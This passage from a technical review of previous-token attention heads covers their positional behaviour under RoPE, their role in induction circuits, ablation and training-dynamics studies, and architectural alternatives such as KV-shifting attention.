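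*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines a head as acting positionally on a text if the score at each position stays the same when earlier tokens trade places, and symbolically if each token's score moves with the token. The paper proves that a head can do both only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score. For heads that come close to both, the variance of the scores is at most the sum of the mean squared deviations from purely positional and purely symbolic behavior. A head that attends sharply to the previous token therefore can't also be symbolic.

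Urrutia and colleagues applied this to gemma-2-2b-it, giving it a list of 256 names with favorite colors. They swapped blocks of text and checked whether the average attention weight stayed with the position (positional) or followed the text (symbolic). Heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers symbolic. Within heads, low frequencies were symbolic and moderately high ones positional, while the very highest gave nearly uniform attention.

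The way that last result was measured probably explains why it seems to contradict the findings on Gemma 7B. A frequency of 1 radian per token completes a cycle every 6.3 tokens, so averaging over blocks of several tokens can hide a peak on a single token. Each frequency was also tested separately, whereas a previous-token head combines several.

Urrutia and colleagues then trained one-head models that could use only a single frequency. Models with a low frequency did poorly at returning the symbol at a requested position, and models with a high frequency did poorly at finding an item by its content. The position task covers the whole input, so a frequency that completes more than one turn over the text confuses distant positions. But finding the previous token depends more on separating adjacent positions.

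### How much the position encoding determines

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, compared previous-token heads across seven models. Li combined each head's query and key matrices into one matrix $M$, so that without RoPE the score is $x_i^\top M x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalized residual-stream vectors. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, while a rotation generally has complex ones. Li therefore measured how rotational a head is by the imaginary share of its eigenvalues $\lambda_r$:

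$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

This is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 0.84 for a rotation by 1 radian. Li ranked the heads within each model by $D$ and recorded where the five strongest previous-token heads fell.

| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned vectors | 23 |
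| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of components | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of components | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all components | 79 |

The RoPE models all rank above the others. A split this clean would occur by chance once in 35 times, which is the strongest evidence seven models can give. The strongest previous-token heads under RoPE are also "rotational" only relative to other heads. Their $D$ is close to that of a random matrix, about 0.61, while the typical head in these models has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45.

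Li suggests that heads in models with learned positions match the vectors of adjacent positions, which needs no rotation. The experiments on GPT-2 small suggest that L4H11 may instead match signals from earlier heads, which would also look symmetric. However, the matrix is not entirely symmetric, and removing its antisymmetric part raised GPT-2's error on repeated text by about 50%.

The evidence on ALiBi comes from one model. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. Li argues that queries and keys therefore need no positional structure, but the penalty alone favors the current token, so a previous-token head must still suppress that token. Even with the current token suppressed, a penalty of 0.5 per token would give the previous token only 39% of the weight in a long text if the scores were otherwise equal.

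To test whether heads depend on RoPE's phase, Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time. For a head tuned to distance 1, this leaves terms of the form $\cos\theta_k\cos\theta_k\Delta$, which are highest at distance 0, so the current token scores higher than the previous one. In Pythia-410m, removing these terms from head 5.2 raised the loss on repeated random sequences from 0.52 to 2.24. In the other two RoPE models, the largest effect also came from altering one of the two strongest previous-token heads. The loss rose from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. Most other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect when Li altered them alone, perhaps because other heads could stand in for them.

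Small models can learn a previous-token head that makes almost no use of the sine terms, even though trained models depend on them. Li trained two-layer models, with four heads per layer, on a task that requires an induction circuit and therefore a previous-token head. With RoPE, the circuit formed after about 940 steps. With a penalty that drove the sine terms to almost zero, it took about 1.4 times as long, but the models still formed a previous-token head and performed as well in the end. A sum of cosines with positive weights is always highest at distance 0, so a head without sine terms must give some cosines negative weights. It also needs the causal mask, because its score is equally high at offsets −1 and +1. It is unknown whether a full-sized model would adapt as easily.

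Forcing $M$ to be symmetric slowed the RoPE models by a factor of 1.66. Their heads could still distinguish left from right because RoPE's rotations are not part of $M$. Models with learned positions slowed far more, from 600 steps to 1,740, so their default solution at this scale is asymmetric. But the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo look largely symmetric. Li points out that those models were trained on about a thousand times more data. Depth may matter too. A two-layer model needs its previous-token head in the first layer to build an induction circuit, and there no earlier heads can supply the signals that L4H11 uses.

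## What previous-token heads do in induction circuits

A previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The best-understood use of that information is in the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue text that has already appeared.

Suppose a text introduces "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D". If the tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", the model receives "Mr D urs ley ... Mr D" and should predict "urs". The circuit does this in two steps:

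1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to "D" and writes information about it into the residual stream. The vector at "urs" now describes both that token and the one before it.
2. At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches keys containing "the previous token was D". The key at "urs" matches, so the head attends there and copies "urs" as its prediction.

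Once the text continues with "urs", the same two heads produce "ley". It hardly matters which tokens are repeated, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

### Why the circuit needs two layers

In the first layer, a key depends only on its token and position, so the key at "urs" contains nothing about "D". A first-layer head at the second "D" can easily attend to the first "D" because the tokens are identical, but the value there also represents "D", so the head would copy "D" instead of "urs".

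One-layer models can get around this only for pairs of tokens they learned in training. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copy earlier tokens to places where they are likely to come next. For example, "Ralph" is usually one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph". The model's weights have to store the connection between these tokens, so this method doesn't work for an unfamiliar name.

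A second layer removes the limit because its keys can include the output of first-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for when a later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it passes on.

Let $e_i$ be the vector of the token at position $i$, $M$ the induction head's combined query-key matrix, and $C$ the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. A perfect previous-token head adds $C e_{j-1}$ to the residual stream at position $j$. If the query comes from the current token alone, and leaving out scaling and normalization, the induction head's score is

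$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M C\, e_{j-1}$$

The second term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If $MC$ gives a high value when the two tokens match, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

The strength of K-composition can be estimated from the weights alone, as

$$\frac{\lVert MC \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F\, \lVert C \rVert_F}$$

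where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is high if the later head reads from the directions in which the earlier head writes. Li used this kind of overlap to rank all the earlier heads for three induction heads in GPT-2 small. L4H11 came first each time, out of 60 heads for L5H1 and L5H5 and out of 72 for L6H9. In Pythia-410m, head 5.2 came first for all three induction heads tested, out of 128 to 176. This shows which heads are connected, though not how much the model relies on the connection.

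Elhage and colleagues reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model composed with a single first-layer head, the previous-token head. They later found a bug in the code behind that result. In the corrected results, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to several recent tokens.

An induction head could also be built without a previous-token head, using a method called pointer arithmetic. An early head could attend to the previous occurrence of the current token and copy its position vector. A later head could then use that vector, shifted forward by one position, as its query. This method requires position vectors in the residual stream, which RoPE models don't have.

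### Editing and removing the heads

An experiment on GPT-2 small tests the circuit by editing L4H11, a previous-token head. The prompt leads the model to repeat a string in which "turtle" follows "ninja", and after the last "ninja" the model predicts "turtle" with 99% probability. The edit redirects L4H11's attention so that "pirate", rather than "turtle", receives the information that "ninja" came before it, and doubles the head's output. The model then assigns "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%.

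This fits the circuit, since the induction head now finds "ninja" in the key at "pirate". But without the doubling, the model's prediction barely changes. Earlier previous-token heads probably still mark "turtle" as the word after "ninja", and L4H11 has to outweigh them. The result comes from one prompt, so it demonstrates the mechanism more than it measures its importance.

Xu removed whole groups of previous-token heads from three larger models. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. In each sequence, a random pair A B appears once among filler, and A appears again at the end. The model has to predict B.

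| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Accuracy was very low even before the removal. OLMo 1B got 20 of the 2,000 sequences right (1%) before it and none after. Random guessing among the roughly 9,900 tokens used for A and B would be right about 0.01% of the time, so the models did have some ability that the removal could reduce, but the test captures only a weak form of induction.

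The controls are a bigger problem. In OLMoE, removing random heads accounts for more than three quarters of the drop. The random-head figures are also identical to those Xu reports for a different experiment, which removed three or four induction heads from each model. The controls therefore probably removed only three or four random heads, too few to match the eight or nine heads removed here.

Other data in the same paper partly fill the gap. To see how much the choice of random heads matters, Xu removed nine different random sets from each model, matched to a larger group of induction heads. Accuracy in Pythia 1B ranged from 0.65% to 36.05% depending on the set, so a single random set is a poor control. But accuracy never fell below 0.65% with any of the 27 random sets, whereas removing the previous-token heads reduced it to 0.30% or less. The comparison is still inexact because previous-token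 heads are concentrated in the earliest layers, where removing heads may do more general damage.

Removing single heads has much less effect. The 124-million-parameter model scores 16.1% on this test with all its heads intact. Removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered the score by at most 1 percentage point, while removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 points. As with the translation encoders, the model seems to depend more on the function than on any particular head.

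### The strongest head is not always the one that matters

Xu also suggests that each model has exactly one extremely selective previous-token head. Xu bases this on the selectivity ratio described earlier, which is 27,776 for the top head in the 124-million-parameter model, 81,792 in Pythia 160M and 23,634 in Pythia 410M. The Pythia 410M head is head 5.2, which Li also identified.

The highest ratio in Pythia 1B is about 98 million. The baseline is probably the head's average measured weight on the other 254 positions. If so, a ratio $r$ corresponds to a weight of $r/(r+254)$ on the previous token, and a ratio of 98 million corresponds to a weight within three millionths of 1. At that extreme, the ratio mostly reflects how close the remaining weights are to zero.

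After this conversion, the claim holds for some models but not all. In OLMo 1B, the strongest head gives the previous token about 0.98 of its attention, and the next strongest gives it 0.72. But Pythia 1B has two heads above 0.999, and OLMoE has three between 0.89 and 0.95. The ablation experiment's threshold, a ratio of 100, corresponds to only 0.28 of a head's attention, so some of the removed heads may attend mostly to other tokens.

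The strongest previous-token head may also come too late in the model to help with induction. In OLMo 1B it is in layer 11, while the two heads that do nearly all of the model's induction on this test are in layers 2 and 4. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so those two heads must get the previous token from weaker previous-token heads in the first few layers.

### How the circuit forms

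Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, their models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models showed no such change.

Li followed the circuit through 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. At first, the heads that would become the main previous-token heads gave the previous token about 0.01 of their attention. This rose to 0.37 by step 512 and 0.95 by step 1,000, in both models. Induction behavior and K-composition followed within the same window. The checkpoints are too far apart to show precisely how much earlier the previous-token heads formed.

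Some previous-token heads develop later than the induction heads. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu dated each head by when its outputs became varied across texts. Five induction heads reached this point between steps 800 and 1,000, and nine previous-token heads between steps 800 and 4,600. This method doesn't show when the attention patterns formed, but the latest previous-token heads were probably not needed for induction to start.

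The timing suggests that induction might depend on the previous-token head forming first. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by giving a model the previous-token pattern from the start. They trained two-layer models on sequences of two images, each followed by a random label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the first two. To predict the third image's label, the model has to find the matching image and copy the label after it. They could hold any part of the network at chosen values throughout training, a method they call clamping.

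With one first-layer head fixed to attend perfectly to the previous token, the loss still stayed on a plateau and then fell suddenly, much as before. Also supplying the copied information made the drop sharper, so that it took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The loss declined smoothly only when the model was given everything needed to find the right label and had only to learn the copying.

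Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts develop together: the previous-token head's attending and copying, the induction head's matching, and its copying of the label to the output. A simplified version of their toy model shows why this produces a plateau. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose that training minimizes

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(t - abc)^2$$

where $t$ is the target. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $bc\,(t - abc)$. While $b$ and $c$ are near zero, $a$ barely improves, and the same is true of the others. As they grow, each speeds up the rest. Fixing $c$ at its final value shortens the plateau but doesn't remove it, because $a$ and $b$ still depend on each other.

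The cause of the delay depends on the data. More image classes slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying. In the trained models, three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, but they did not pair one-to-one with induction heads. Each was enough by itself to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy.

### How much the simple account explains

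The two-step account accurately describes the core mechanism, but it leaves out much of what induction heads do on ordinary text. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) measured how much it leaves out, using a two-layer model with one clear previous-token head and two induction heads. They replaced the activity along every path through the network that the account treats as irrelevant with activity from an unrelated text. If the account were complete, the loss on each token would stay the same.

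In the simple account, an induction head's query and value come straight from the tokens, and its key comes only from the previous-token head. This account scored 28.2% on a scale where 100% means no change and 0% means the result is as bad as scrambling everything that passes through the induction heads. Tested separately, the claims scored 48.7% for the query, 64.1% for the value and 53.3% for the key.

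Three additions raised the score to 73.5%. Several first-layer heads attend largely to the current token, and the induction heads also use their output. Including this output brought the score to 48.6%. Allowing matches over the last three tokens rather than one brought it to 55.2%, which suggests that the induction heads respond more strongly when a longer phrase repeats. The rest of the increase came from accounting for one induction head that also attends to words that are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them.

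Causal scrubbing, a related and more general method, leads to a similar conclusion for a model of the same design. On tokens chosen because induction helps predict what follows, the simple account recovered 35% of the induction heads' contribution to the average loss, and a more detailed account recovered 89%. Part of that improvement came from allowing for irregularities in the previous-token head. For example, at "ve" in "I've", the head skips the apostrophe and attends to "I".

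Both results concern very small models. They show that induction heads combine the previous-token head's output with other information about the recent text, but they don't suggest that the previous-token head is unimportant.

### Other uses of the previous token

In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads also contribute to indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, a previous-token head copies information about the first "John" to the word after it, and an induction head at the second "John" attends there. The induction head's output indicates that "John" is repeated, and later heads use this information to steer the model away from that name.

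Gemma-2 9B uses previous-token heads in off-by-one addition, where examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 lead it to add one to the next sum as well. The mechanism resembles induction, but it carries over an operation from the examples instead of a token.

Previous-token heads can also help combine the tokens of a name, even in text with no repetition. Later layers can recognize "Dursley" at "ley" only if information about "D" and "urs" has reached that token. Two previous-token heads in successive layers can move information two positions. Elhage and colleagues suggest this is why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. Later work did find some heads that favor a distance of two.

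### Building the shift into the architecture

If the previous-token head's role in induction is to put each token's information into the next token's key, the architecture can do this directly. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, replace each key and value with a mixture of the current one and the one before it:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1} \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

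Each head has its own learned values for the four coefficients. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, the position of "urs" has the key of "D" and the value of "urs". A head at the second "D" can then match "D" and copy "urs" in a single layer.

One attention layer with shifted keys and values can provably implement induction, and experiments on random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens confirmed this. A one-layer model with ordinary attention struggled to learn the task. A two-layer ordinary model and a one-layer shifted model both learned it perfectly, but the shifted model learned much faster. The shifted model had no advantage in memorizing fixed three-token sequences, which doesn't require induction.

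They also trained language models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters and reported better performance or faster learning than with ordinary attention. Models of that size can form induction circuits without help, so the benefit can't come from making induction possible. One explanation the paper offers is that their method saves space in the residual stream. An ordinary circuit has to store information about "D" at "urs", even when that information doesn't help predict "ley".
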